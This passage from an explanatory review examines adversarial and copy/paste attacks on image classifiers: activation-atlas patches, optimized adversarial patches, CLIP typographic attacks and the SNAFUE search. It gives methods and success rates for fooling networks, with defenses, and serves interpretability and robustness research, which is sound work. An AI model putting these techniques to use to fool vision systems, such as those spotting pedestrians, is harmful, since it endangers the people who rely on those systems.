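Using training photos probably made the attacks look weaker than they are. InceptionV1 had learned to label these photos correctly, so it should usually be more confident about them than about new ones, which makes their labels harder to change. The validation photos would have been a more natural choice for estimating how well the attack works in general, but with 50 per class, the estimates would have been much rougher.

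The most serious limitation is how Carter and colleagues chose the three class pairs from the 499,500 possible among 1,000 classes. They say that not all comparisons reveal such patches, and that some of the pictures in the plots have no effect when something similar is pasted into a photo. But they don't say how many comparisons they looked at. If they found three good pairs after looking at five, the network has many faults like these, and the atlas is a very good way to find them. If they looked at 200, the faults are either much rarer or much harder to see. The test on 1,000 photos can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measures only how well the patches work once they have been found.

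They also tested only one network, and the three cases may differ in how well they carry over to others. If an imbalance in the photos causes the noodle error, any classifier trained on the same photos could learn it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) gives examples of this for other classes. Four different ImageNet classifiers labeled its photos of bird feeders "hummingbird" even though no hummingbird was visible, and the paper attributes such errors mainly to the training set. The baseball error depends more on which detectors a particular network forms. Noodles would therefore probably fool other networks more consistently than baseballs would. Testing the same patches on several networks would show whether they do.

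### Patches made by optimization

Carter and colleagues compare their patches to adversarial patches, which a computer designs to fool a classifier as reliably as possible. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the method. It starts with an arbitrary patch and improves it as follows:

- Choose a random photo, and paste in the patch at a random location after randomly rotating and resizing it.
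- Compute the probability that the classifier gives to the target class, such as "toaster".
- Compute how a small change to each pixel of the patch would change the logarithm of this probability, and adjust the pixels accordingly.
- Repeat with many other photos, locations, rotations and sizes.

The goal is the patch $\hat p$ with the highest average log probability:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

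Here $\hat y$ is the target class, and $A(p,x,l,t)$ is photo $x$ with the patch $p$ transformed by $t$ and inserted at location $l$. Because the average covers many photos, the patch has to work whatever else is in the picture.

Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves, favors patches that work consistently across photos. Suppose that one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.9 in one photo and 0.1 in another, while a second patch gives it 0.5 in both. The average probability is the same, but the average logarithm is −1.20 for the first patch and −0.69 for the second, so the second scores higher. The benefit of raising the target logit a little is proportional to one minus the target's current probability. A photo where "toaster" is at 2% therefore has almost 20 times as much influence on the next adjustment as one where it is at 95%, so the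 procedure concentrates on the photos where the patch doesn't yet work. Nobody adjusts a picture of noodles in this way, which helps explain why the hand-made patches failed on half of the photos.

Brown and colleagues optimized one patch against five ImageNet classifiers at once and others against a single classifier. They also optimized a patch against four of the classifiers and tested it on the fifth, to see whether it would fool a network the attacker had no access to. For each patch size, they inserted the patch at random places in 400 test photos. As a control, they inserted a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the classifiers much less often than the optimized patches did. The patch had to be fairly large to fool the fifth classifier reliably.

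The patches also worked as printed stickers. One of the five classifiers, VGG16, identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a sticker next to the banana, VGG16 classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. They could also disguise a patch as a tie-dye peace sign without making it much less effective. The sticker worked on a phone app they hadn't designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

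They suggest that the attack exploits how ImageNet is set up. Each photo has one correct label even if it shows several things, so a classifier must learn to pick out the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent than any real object. The relabeling by Volkov and colleagues complicates this a little, because the original label usually comes from the search term that produced the photo and often doesn't match the most prominent object. Still, the label probably refers to something conspicuous in most photos, so the explanation could be right in most cases.

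Noodles change which of two already close classes scores higher, and when they become the most prominent thing in the photo, the label should be "carbonara". An adversarial patch, by contrast, has to make its target class outscore every other class in every kind of photo. If a banana has a logit of 15 and "toaster" starts at 3, the patch must make up a difference of 12, whereas photo A needs a shift of just over 1.

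### Reliability and explanation

Carter and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial patches are "far more effective" than the hand-made ones. The comparison understates the difference, because the hand-made patches had an easier task. They only had to make one network mistake photos from one class for a similar class. A fair comparison would use the same network, photos, target class and patch size.

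Patch size in particular can change the success rate a lot. In *Attacks on multimodal models* (2024), optimized patches 32 pixels wide fooled models similar to CLIP about 40% of the time, no more often than the hand-made patches fooled InceptionV1. Patches twice as wide succeeded about 70–90% of the time.

Casper and colleagues, who also reproduced the three atlas attacks automatically, compared natural pictures more directly with patches that they had optimized with an image generator. They used both to try to make a classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects. The optimized patches usually worked on more than half of the photos, but only one of the 1,000 natural pictures did. Natural pictures thus seem to be much weaker when the two classes have little in common, and the choice of similar classes was probably important to the success of the noodles and the baseball.

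Optimized patches still work against newer architectures. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches designed for convolutional networks fooled one vision transformer 66% of the time and another, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, 40% of the time. So an attacker who only wants a wrong label has little reason to study an atlas. In *Shark or Baseball?*, MacSurfer's copy of a WIRED article, Olah agreed that saboteurs have easier and subtler methods, but he was excited that people could learn enough about the inside of a network to fool it.

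An optimized patch gives much less insight into why it works. It shows that a small region can override the rest of a photo, and it gives a rough idea of how bad an attack could be. Its appearance is sometimes a clue. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) found that such patches often resemble the target class, including one that looked like an orange and made a classifier mistake a chimpanzee for an orange. But as Casper and colleagues point out, a patch with a recognizable feature may work because of some other pattern that people don't notice, so it takes more tests to tell which one is responsible.

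Carter and colleagues guessed from the plot that the network uses noodles as evidence for a wok, and chose a picture of noodles that the computer had not adjusted. If the guess had been wrong, the picture would probably have done no better than random noise. The test partly addresses Olah's worry, in the article MacSurfer reproduces, that in interpretability "maybe you're fooling yourself" by seeing familiar concepts in a network's pictures. It is good evidence that noodles favor "wok", but it doesn't establish that an imbalance in the photos is the reason.

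The two kinds of patch also call for different remedies. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) protects vision transformers from optimized patches by finding the parts of an image whose internal statistics differ most from those of clean photos and scrambling them. With this defense, accuracy under attack is within 2–3% of accuracy on clean photos. A photo of noodles is a clean photo, so the defense would probably miss it. Even if it caught pasted noodles, it wouldn't stop the network from mistaking a real frying pan full of noodles for a wok, which is the more likely problem in practice. Correcting that mistake requires changing what the network has learned, and knowing that noodles cause it is more useful for that than having a sticker that works 99% of the time.

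However, someone has to find the noodles first, which in the atlas cases meant choosing two classes, examining the plot, noticing something odd and trying out pictures. Carter and colleagues conceded that a different approach would most likely be better for a systematic search, although the class activation atlases had revealed such patches before anyone knew to look for them.

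## Other attacks designed by people: pasted objects and written words

The noodles, the baseball and the steam locomotive are examples of what later papers call copy/paste attacks, in which someone inserts one natural picture into another and causes a misclassification that people wouldn't expect from either picture. No computer adjusts the pasted picture, so the attack works only if the network already responds to the object in a way it shouldn't. A successful attack is therefore good evidence about the network if someone predicted it, but much weaker evidence if they found it by trying hundreds of objects.

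Other researchers have derived such predictions from logical formulas, written descriptions, single neurons and synthetic images instead of an atlas.

### Formulas for single neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied a ResNet-18 classifier trained to recognize scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes. They described each of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer with a logical formula, which a computer finds as follows:

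- Run a set of photos through the network, and mark the pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%.
- Compare these pixels with labels that people have drawn on the same photos. The labels cover 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts, colors and whole scenes.
- Keep the ten concepts that match best, and extend each one with a further concept, using AND, OR or NOT.
- Keep the ten best of these formulas, and repeat until they contain ten concepts.

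The score for a match is the intersection over union (IoU). For a neuron $n$ and a formula $L$, it is

$$\text{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{\text{pixels where } n \text{ is active and } L \text{ is true}}{\text{pixels where } n \text{ is active or } L \text{ is true}}$$

Suppose that a neuron is active on 100 pixels. Here is how three formulas might score:

| Formula | Pixels where it is true | Of these, active | IoU |
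|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 300 | 70 | 70/330 = 0.21 |
| Water OR river | 340 | 80 | 80/360 = 0.22 |
| (Water OR river) AND NOT blue | 140 | 75 | 75/165 = 0.45 |

Excluding blue water loses 5 of the active pixels but also removes 195 inactive ones, so the score doubles. Mu and Andreas found the last formula for a real neuron, but the numbers here are invented. Real scores were much lower, averaging 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with ten. If the neuron and the formula mark equally large areas, a score of 0.099 means only about 18% of each area overlaps. Some of the mismatch comes from stretching the neuron's coarse grid of activations over a detailed photo, but the formulas clearly leave a lot unexplained.

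The layer comes just before the output, so each neuron contributes to each class through a fixed weight, as at mixed5b in InceptionV1. To design an attack, Mu and Andreas looked at the neurons with the largest weights for a scene and searched those neurons' formulas for a concept that didn't belong in the scene. One neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photo of a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

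This is much like finding a baseball among the pictures for "great white shark", except that the oddity is a word. A computer can search thousands of formulas for odd combinations, whereas a person has to look at an atlas. But a formula can contain only concepts that people have labeled. One neuron got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because it detects vertical rails, which had no label. A picture of the input that most activates the neuron might have made this obvious. The method also treats neurons one at a time, so unlike an atlas, it can't show combinations of neurons.

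The formulas also give some evidence on whether errors like the baseball come from resemblance or coincidence. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand. For 28 of them, the words in the formula seemed unrelated but the things looked alike, as with the vertical rails. Another 40 responded to at least some things with no apparent connection. So about 41% of the 68 neurons with seemingly unrelated words had a visual explanation. These counts suggest that both kinds of overlap are common, though they depend on human judgment, and people may see resemblances too readily.

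### Errors that other networks share

Mu and Andreas tested some of their edited photos on three other networks trained on the same scenes: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The igloo didn't have the same effect on all of them, so the researchers considered that error an artifact of one network. Another edit had a more consistent effect. A neuron for water that isn't blue was a major contributor to "swimming hole", and when they made the water in a photo blue, many of the models switched to "grotto". They took this as a sign that the networks had learned the same bias from the training photos.

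One would expect this pattern if noodles fool many networks and baseballs fool few. But it's only weak evidence for this, because the two edits differ in other ways. Changing the color of the water alters a large part of the scene, while an igloo covers one area of a corridor. A fairer comparison would use pasted objects of the same size, some chosen because they often appear with the target class and others because they resemble something in it.

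Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. The classifier generally kept the original label if the object was too small. Otherwise, the igloo worked quite reliably, while a cradle pasted into a street produced "fire escape" less consistently. Washing machines pasted onto a forest path could produce "viaduct" but sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead, perhaps because a row of round doors looks like a row of arches. Mu and Andreas did not test the attacks on a large set of photos, so there is no success rate to compare with the roughly 40% for the atlas patches.

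Mu and Andreas used the same method on a network that classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", and made the network more likely to predict "contradiction". In one example, the first sentence described three women preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the second was "The ladies are cooking." When they changed the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking," the network predicted a contradiction, although the sentences are compatible.

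In this network, the better a formula fit a neuron, the less accurate the network was on examples where that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31). The difference makes sense, because a concept like "water" is useful for recognizing scenes, while a rule about one word is a poor way to judge whether two sentences agree. An easily understood feature, including one pictured clearly in an atlas, can therefore be either sensible or a shortcut.

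### Sentences instead of formulas

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) described neurons in ordinary language instead of using a fixed list of concepts. Its system, MILAN, collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most and highlights the regions responsible. It then generates a description of what those regions have in common, using models trained on 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for about 20,000 neurons.

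A captioning model tends to prefer vague descriptions, since these are rarely wrong. MILAN counteracts this by scoring a description $d$ of the highlighted regions $E$ with

$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

The first term is high if a person is likely to write this description for these regions. The second raises the score of descriptions that people rarely use for neurons in general. For example, if "water" has a probability of 3% for these regions and 0.2% overall, and "splashes of water" has 2% for these regions and 0.001% overall, their scores are −2.26 and −1.61. MILAN therefore outputs "splashes of water", although "water" is more likely for these regions.

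To find candidates for an attack, Hernandez and colleagues looked for neurons whose descriptions contained words with very different meanings. One neuron's description mentioned both animals and vehicles, and its weights strongly influenced the labels "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photo, the network's prediction changed to "amphibian", which they describe as completely unrelated to the pasted object.

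However, "amphibian" in ImageNet is the class for amphibious vehicles, and frogs, newts and salamanders have their own classes. The network therefore misclassified one military vehicle as another, which is a fairly ordinary error and no evidence that it confuses vehicles with animals. The label "hermit crab" would have been much more convincing evidence of that confusion. A successful prediction still needs checking, because the label here changed roughly as expected but the explanation for the change was probably wrong.

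MILAN's mistakes could also mislead someone designing an attack. It described one neuron as responding to "noodle dishes" when the images included brass instruments, and for another that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes. The second mistake is particularly unhelpful because the omitted response is the one an attacker would want to know about. An atlas avoids captioning errors because it doesn't generate captions, but viewers have to interpret the images themselves.

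Hernandez and colleagues also deleted neurons from a classifier in different orders. Deleting the neurons whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words lowered accuracy substantially less than deleting random neurons. If the same is true of detectors like the one for sharks and baseballs, removing them might prevent some attacks with little loss of accuracy. But the network may depend on the same neuron to recognize a rare class, and a small drop in average accuracy could hide a large drop for that class.

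### Written words that fool CLIP

Written words can fool CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without any pasted picture. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photos, drawings and writing. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, to spiders, and to an image of the word "spider". They reasoned that a written word might have the same effect as the object, and called this a typographic attack. In their best-known example, CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod when the apple has a label with "iPod" written on it.

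To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues added eight copies of a word to each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photos, always in the same places. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image features and counted a success if its top class changed to the target. These are four of their nine attacks:

| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
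| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time. This was a harder task than turning frying pans into woks, because the photos came from many classes and most had nothing in common with the target. Covering part of the photo probably doesn't explain the change, since random damage might cause an error but would rarely lead to "waste container" out of 1,000 classes. It is less clear how much the attacks depend on repeating the word eight times.

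Goh and colleagues found the attack texts in two ways. For "piggy bank", "waste container" and "Siamese cat", they looked through neurons that seemed sensitive to particular words. The text "$$$" came from what OpenAI describes as a finance neuron, which responds to both piggy banks and that string. For the other six classes, including "pizza", "rifle" and "shark", they tried short class names until they found ones that worked.

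So most of these attacks didn't require looking at neurons. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the group discovered that it used text to classify images. Once people know this, writing the name of the target class is an obvious attack. The neurons were most useful for suggesting less obvious texts, such as "meow" and "$$$", but these two had the lowest success rates in the table. Shan Carter also made activation atlases of CLIP during the project, but Goh and colleagues don't credit the atlases with any of the attacks.

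CLIP learned from images and captions on the internet, where text in a picture is often excellent evidence of what the caption will mention. Reading is therefore useful, but it causes errors when the text is wrong or irrelevant. This cause differs from those in the noodle and baseball examples, because the word "trash" doesn't look like a bin and a bin doesn't need to have the word on it. Some CLIP neurons do seem to have a version of the baseball problem, in which words are spelled alike instead of objects looking alike. For example, one neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

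These attacks are also unusually easy to carry out. Anyone can attack CLIP with a handwritten word without knowing anything about its neurons, whereas Carter and colleagues needed access to InceptionV1's activations to find the baseball.

### Making a network ignore text

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) describe models such as CLIP and SigLIP as still vulnerable to typographic attacks, and provide datasets for measuring the effect. Their benchmark compares three counterfactual versions of the same image. This is a better design than comparing different photos with and without text, because the difficulty of the photo stays the same. Attacks on CLIP succeed more often when the attacker considers how similar a word is to the image before choosing it. This fits the idea that an attack needs less strength when the target class already has some support.

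One way to reduce the danger from written words is to find the parts of the network that respond to text and switch them off. Hernandez and colleagues tried this on a small classifier that they had deliberately made vulnerable. They trained it on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half of the training images. Its accuracy was 69.9% on ordinary test images but 58.8% when every image had a random class name in the corner.

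MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined mentioned text, words or letters. Deleting 13 of these neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the loss. When the same procedure could delete any neuron, not only those MILAN had linked to text, accuracy rose by less than 1 point. The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the misleading images to decide how many neurons to delete. When they chose the number using only ordinary validation images, they deleted 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points.

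*Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) applies a similar idea to CLIP itself. It identifies the attention heads (components that pass information between parts of an image) that attend most strongly to written text, and switches them off when the model runs. The method needs no retraining, so it also works on models with billions of parameters. It improved robustness by up to 19.6% on a version of ImageNet-100 with added text, while accuracy on ordinary benchmarks remained high. This also helps explain why the attacks work, since information about written words reaches CLIP's output through parts of the network at least partly separate from those that recognize objects.

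Whether to switch them off depends on the task. A system that sorts fruit has little need to read labels people stick on the fruit, but one that identifies documents or street signs needs to read. Noodles pose a similar problem because they are reasonable evidence for a wok when nothing better is available. The reliance on noodles may be harder to remove, though, because nobody has shown that a few components are used only to detect them.

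### A traffic light beside a bee

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked for ideas in optimized patches. Ordinary adversarial patches are hard to interpret, so they optimized the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, instead of optimizing pixels directly. The goal was still to make a classifier predict the target class across many photos, but using the generator made recognizable features more likely in the patches. They also penalized high-frequency patterns.

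Casper and colleagues used synthetic patches to design copy/paste attacks on ResNet-50. For each pair of source and target classes, they made several patches, looked for motifs that resembled real objects, and pasted photos of those objects into photos of the source class. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained colored circles, so the researchers guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect. When they added one to a photo of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

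This is a big change. "Fly" had a probability of at most 45% before the traffic light was added, and "bee" had at most 3% afterward. The odds of "fly" relative to "bee" therefore rose by a factor of at least 39, so the difference between the two logits shifted by at least 3.7. The classifier's initial confidence in "bee" was not very high, so a smaller shift might have been enough to change the label.

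There is much less evidence on how often these attacks work than there is for the atlas patches. For most of their attacks, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural pictures. They displayed the 6 photos, out of 50, in which the pasted picture most increased the classifier's confidence in the target class. These examples show that pasting in a traffic light can make the classifier label a bee as a fly, but the effect is probably smaller in the average photo.

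In a control from the same study, Casper and colleagues pasted small natural images of randomly chosen target classes into random photos, and the average confidence in the target was only 0.24%. Since pasted pictures usually have so little effect, the similarity between bees and flies probably matters a lot, as it does for frying pans and woks.

Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, used an even simpler kind of feature, black curves. They optimized the curves to fool a classifier and had people redraw them by hand. With three curves per image, the redrawn versions fooled ResNet-50 on 208 of 400 images. From one of these drawings, they inferred that three small circles make the network classify a helicopter as an airplane, and they fooled it again by drawing circles on other helicopters.

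Synthetic features can also be used for training. For five pairs of similar classes, Casper and colleagues trained the classifier on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images. Its accuracy at distinguishing the two classes rose by an average of 42 percentage points. The pairs included all three from the atlas, with gains of 39 points for great white sharks and grey whales, 47 for frying pans and woks, and 49 for scuba divers and snorkels. These are large improvements against the synthetic attacks, but Casper and colleagues didn't report whether pasting in the original patches, such as baseballs or noodles, still caused errors. That would have been a natural test of whether the training had fixed the faults that the atlas revealed.

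### The comparison with the atlas

Casper and colleagues argue that their method improves on earlier ones because it takes the source class into account. Formulas and descriptions reveal whichever odd combinations a network has, but they don't allow a search for something that makes the network classify a bee as a fly. An atlas comes closer, since it can show features that favor one class over another. To compare their method with the atlas approach, Casper and colleagues built a baseline "inspired by" the work of Carter and colleagues.

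They optimized images to maximize the output for each class and examined six per class. They found limited evidence of features resembling traffic lights in the images for "fly". They had also found that adding a blue object to a photo of an Indian elephant could make the network call it an African elephant, but the optimized images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". They concluded that their own method might be better at discovering some weaknesses, particularly when the source and target classes are similar.

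This is reasonable evidence against relying on images optimized for a class. But the baseline didn't use an atlas, so it doesn't test the atlas directly. Three differences matter:

- An image optimized for "fly" shows what raises that output most. An atlas shows averages of activations from many real photos, including weaker evidence that optimization may ignore.
- The baseline shows each class separately. Carter and colleagues' plots compare two classes directly, with shared evidence in the middle.
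- Six images per class can show only a few features, while a plot of two classes can show many more.

The noodles illustrate the second difference. An image optimized for "wok" could consist mainly of round, dark pans. These also support "frying pan", so the image would be of little help in working out how to change the classifier's answer from one to the other. The plot separated the noodles from this shared evidence.

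Still, Casper and colleagues may be right that an atlas would miss the traffic light, because its attributions come from the photos in which the activations occurred. At an early or middle layer, a traffic light in a street might not support "fly", even if a traffic light next to a bee does. An atlas restricted to activations that matter for "fly" would then leave it out. This is much less of a problem at the last layer of ResNet-50, where each activation contributes a fixed amount to each class, although activations there depend on a large part of the photo.

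A fairly simple way to test this directly would be to measure how much the last-layer activations for photos of traffic lights favor "fly" over "bee", then repeat the measurement with the traffic lights pasted beside bees. If the traffic lights favor "fly" in both settings, a plot comparing the two classes should be able to show them. If they favor "fly" only beside bees, the synthetic patches have revealed an effect that an atlas of ordinary photos can't show. The people reading the plot would also need not to know the answer, because a colored circle is much easier to notice when one is looking for a traffic light.

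Both methods rely on a person for the last steps, which are to recognize a motif, think of an object and find a suitable picture of it. This limits how many pairs of classes anyone can examine. SNAFUE, a later method from Casper's group, automates these steps.

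## Finding the same pasted-image attacks without a person

Casper and colleagues designed SNAFUE ("Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings") to find copy/paste attacks automatically. They tested it on ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier with a different architecture from InceptionV1. Given a source class and a target class, SNAFUE returns ten natural pictures that push photos of the source class toward the target label. A person only has to work out what the ten pictures have in common.

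### The search

Synthetic patches fool a network reliably but are hard to interpret. SNAFUE therefore uses them as a guide to natural pictures that the network represents in a similar way. For each pair of classes, the steps are:

- Optimize 30 synthetic patches with an image generator, much as in the experiments with bees and flies, and keep the ten most effective. A penalty discourages patches that look like the target class.
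- Run these ten patches and 265,457 natural pictures through ResNet18, and record the 512 numbers that the network computes for each one just before the output. This list is the picture's embedding.
- Compute the cosine similarity between every natural picture and every synthetic patch, and rank the natural pictures by their highest similarity.
- Leave out any picture for which the target class is among the network's ten highest-scoring classes, and keep the top 300 of the rest.
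- Paste each of these at random places into the 50 validation photos of the source class, and keep the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target class.

Most of the natural pictures come from ImageNet, and the rest come from collections for studying surfaces, textures and objects. The collections the paper lists add up to 20,000 fewer pictures than the total it gives. Each pasted picture covers about 15% of the photo it is pasted onto.

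The ten synthetic patches should share whatever fools the network, while other details vary by accident. Before comparing embeddings, SNAFUE therefore gives neuron $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the neuron's average activation over the synthetic patches and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation. Here is how this works for three invented neurons and three patches:

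| Neuron | Activations for the patches | Average | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fur | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wheel | 0, 0, 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |

The wheel appears in only one patch, so the search ignores it. This makes the results more coherent, but it may also remove the rarer feature if two different features can each fool the network.

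Another weight is meant to give more effective patches more influence by multiplying each patch's whole embedding by a number between 0 and 1. As the paper describes it, this would have almost no effect, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. It would only remove the least effective patch, which gets a weight of 0.

Testing all the natural pictures on 50 photos would take about 13 million classifications per pair of classes, whereas testing 300 of them takes 15,000. Most of the computation goes into making the synthetic patches, since each one has to be inserted into photos 2,048 times and the gradients computed. Casper and colleagues found that making 4 to 64 synthetic patches gave similar results, while testing more natural pictures improved the results. They caution that redundant synthetic patches may all exploit the same weakness and leave others undiscovered.

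The synthetic patches may not be needed. ResNet18 computes each logit as a weighted sum of the same 512 numbers, so one could rank the natural pictures directly by how much more they support the target class than the source class, as on the horizontal axis of a two-class atlas plot. If the top 300 pictures worked equally well, the step that takes the most computation would be unnecessary.

### A filter that can remove the best evidence

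The filter is supposed to exclude pictures of the target class, because it isn't surprising that a small picture of a wok makes a network classify an image as a wok. But the filter relies on the network's own scores. A photo of noodles might well have "wok" among its ten highest-scoring classes, below "carbonara", and SNAFUE would then discard the photo because noodles raise the network's score for "wok". In general, the more strongly a feature supports the wrong class, the more likely the filter is to remove pictures of it.

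The filter also lets through some pictures that it should remove. For example, SNAFUE chose pictures of African elephants to make the network classify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant. Having a separate model or a person judge what each picture shows, instead of the classifier under test, would probably reduce both problems.

### Reproducing the nine known attacks

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used SNAFUE to look for all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. They measured the success rate of a patch as

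$$\text{success rate} = P(\text{target label} \mid \text{patch}) - P(\text{target label} \mid \text{no patch}),$$

where each $P$ is the share of source photos that get the target label. The subtraction doesn't remove errors that come from covering part of the photo.

These are the average success rates of the ten patches for each pair:

| Earlier work | Source class | Target class | Average success rate |
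|---|---|---|---|
| Activation atlases | Snorkel | Scuba diver | 33.8% |
| Activation atlases | Grey whale | Great white shark | 32.6% |
| Activation atlases | Frying pan | Wok | 30.6% |
| Synthetic patches | Bee | Fly | 25.0% |
| Synthetic patches | Indian elephant | African elephant | 40.8% |
| Synthetic patches | Pufferfish | Lionfish | 23.6% |
| Neuron descriptions | Container ship | Amphibian | 67.2% |
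| Neuron descriptions | Pretzel | Hermit crab | 92.8% |
| Neuron descriptions | Snowplow | Jeep | 82.4% |

The last three rates are not comparable with the others, because each comes from a single photo, the one in the original example. Hernandez and colleagues presumably chose photos on which their attacks worked.

For the atlas pairs, SNAFUE's rates of 31–34% are a little lower than the roughly 40% for the hand-made patches. The comparison is rough because Carter and colleagues attacked a different network, used training photos, and didn't subtract existing errors. Still, SNAFUE tested 300 candidates for each pair and wasn't clearly better than people who had looked at an atlas and picked ten pictures.

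SNAFUE's rates are also somewhat too high, because it used the same 50 photos to choose the ten patches and to score them. If all 300 candidates really worked on 20% of photos, with independent outcomes, the ten that did best on these 50 photos would average about 33%. The actual inflation is probably much smaller, because the atlas test suggests that different patches tend to fail on the same photos. Choosing the patches on training photos and scoring them on validation photos would avoid the problem.

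### What a second network suggests about the cause

In most of the nine cases, the patches had features similar to those in the earlier work, and SNAFUE also found some new ones. The similarity matters more than the success rates, because a search through hundreds of thousands of pictures will probably find something that works for almost any pair of similar classes. There is no obvious reason for it to find the same thing as a person studying another network.

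These errors may come from something the two networks share, most obviously the training photos, which would explain the noodles better than the baseball. But both networks are also convolutional and had to separate the same 1,000 classes, so they may have formed similar detectors for red and white edges. A feature that appears in both networks therefore isn't necessarily a sign of a fault in the data.

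Casper, Li and colleagues did not set out to test this. Trying the original noodles and baseball on several networks would be more informative if some had been trained on photos other than ImageNet's. If noodles fooled only the networks trained on ImageNet, while baseballs fooled a few networks in each group, the two errors would have the causes that Carter and colleagues suspected. Researchers could also ask people who don't know about the earlier attacks to describe SNAFUE's patches, because someone looking for a baseball may be too ready to see one.

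### A search of 5,000 pairs

Casper and colleagues then ran SNAFUE on a much larger scale. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they targeted the five classes to which the network gave the highest average confidence on photos of that class. They obtained ten patches for each of the 5,000 pairs of classes, or 50,000 in total.

Of these, 3,451 (6.9%) worked on at least half of the source photos. As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the center of photos of the target class, tested them in the same proportion, and got 10.4%. Even pieces of the real target usually failed on more than half of the source photos, and SNAFUE's pictures succeeded about two-thirds as often as those pieces did. This makes 6.9% much more impressive than it looks alone, although some of SNAFUE's pictures also resemble the target class.

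The successful patches were concentrated in relatively few pairs. In 963 of the 5,000 pairs (about 19%), at least one patch worked on at least half of the photos, and these pairs had an average of 3.6 successful patches each. In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch changed the label of at least one photo to the target class. This last result is weak because each pair had 500 combinations of patch and photo, and the network already tended to confuse the two classes, so a few photos were probably close to changing anyway.

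*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* leaves open how many comparisons one has to examine to find three good ones. If about one in five similar pairs has a natural patch that works half of the time, as the 19% suggests, then 15 pairs would be enough on average, provided that people could spot the relevant feature whenever it was there. This estimate comes from a different network and from patches that had an advantage in scoring, but it suggests that the atlas cases were not so rare that finding them would require searching hundreds of pairs.

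The results were much worse for pairs with little in common, such as clothing and traffic-related objects, where only one of the 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photos. Casper and colleagues had chosen ten clothing classes and ten traffic classes because a vehicle that misses a pedestrian is dangerous. The most successful pair was "suit" and "traffic light", for which pictures of orange circles had an average success rate of 22.6%, compared with 99.2% for the synthetic patches. Orange circles look like the lamps of a traffic light, so even this case may not involve a surprising feature.

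Casper, Li and colleagues add that 54% of the 1,000 patches worked on at least one photo, and that 87 of the 100 pairs had such a patch. They leave open whether the low success rate is a limitation of SNAFUE or of natural pictures in general. The similarity scores could help answer this. If the best natural matches for these synthetic patches score much lower than those for related classes, the collection probably contains nothing the network represents in the same way, and a larger collection might do better.

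### Faults of data and faults of representation

Casper, Li and colleagues distinguish errors that reflect biases in the training data from errors in what the network learned from it. Their examples are:

| Source class | Pasted picture | Wrong label | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Cat | Carton | Data |
| Bicycle built for two | Young child | Tricycle | Data |
| Great white shark | Black and white bird | Killer whale | Representation |
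| Frying pan | Parallel lines | Spatula | Representation |
| Rock crab | Red or orange car | Fiddler crab | Representation |

The noodles and the baseball differ in much the same way. Cats like to sit in boxes and young children ride tricycles, so the training photos probably show these things together. A black and white bird has similar coloring to a killer whale but would seldom appear beside one.

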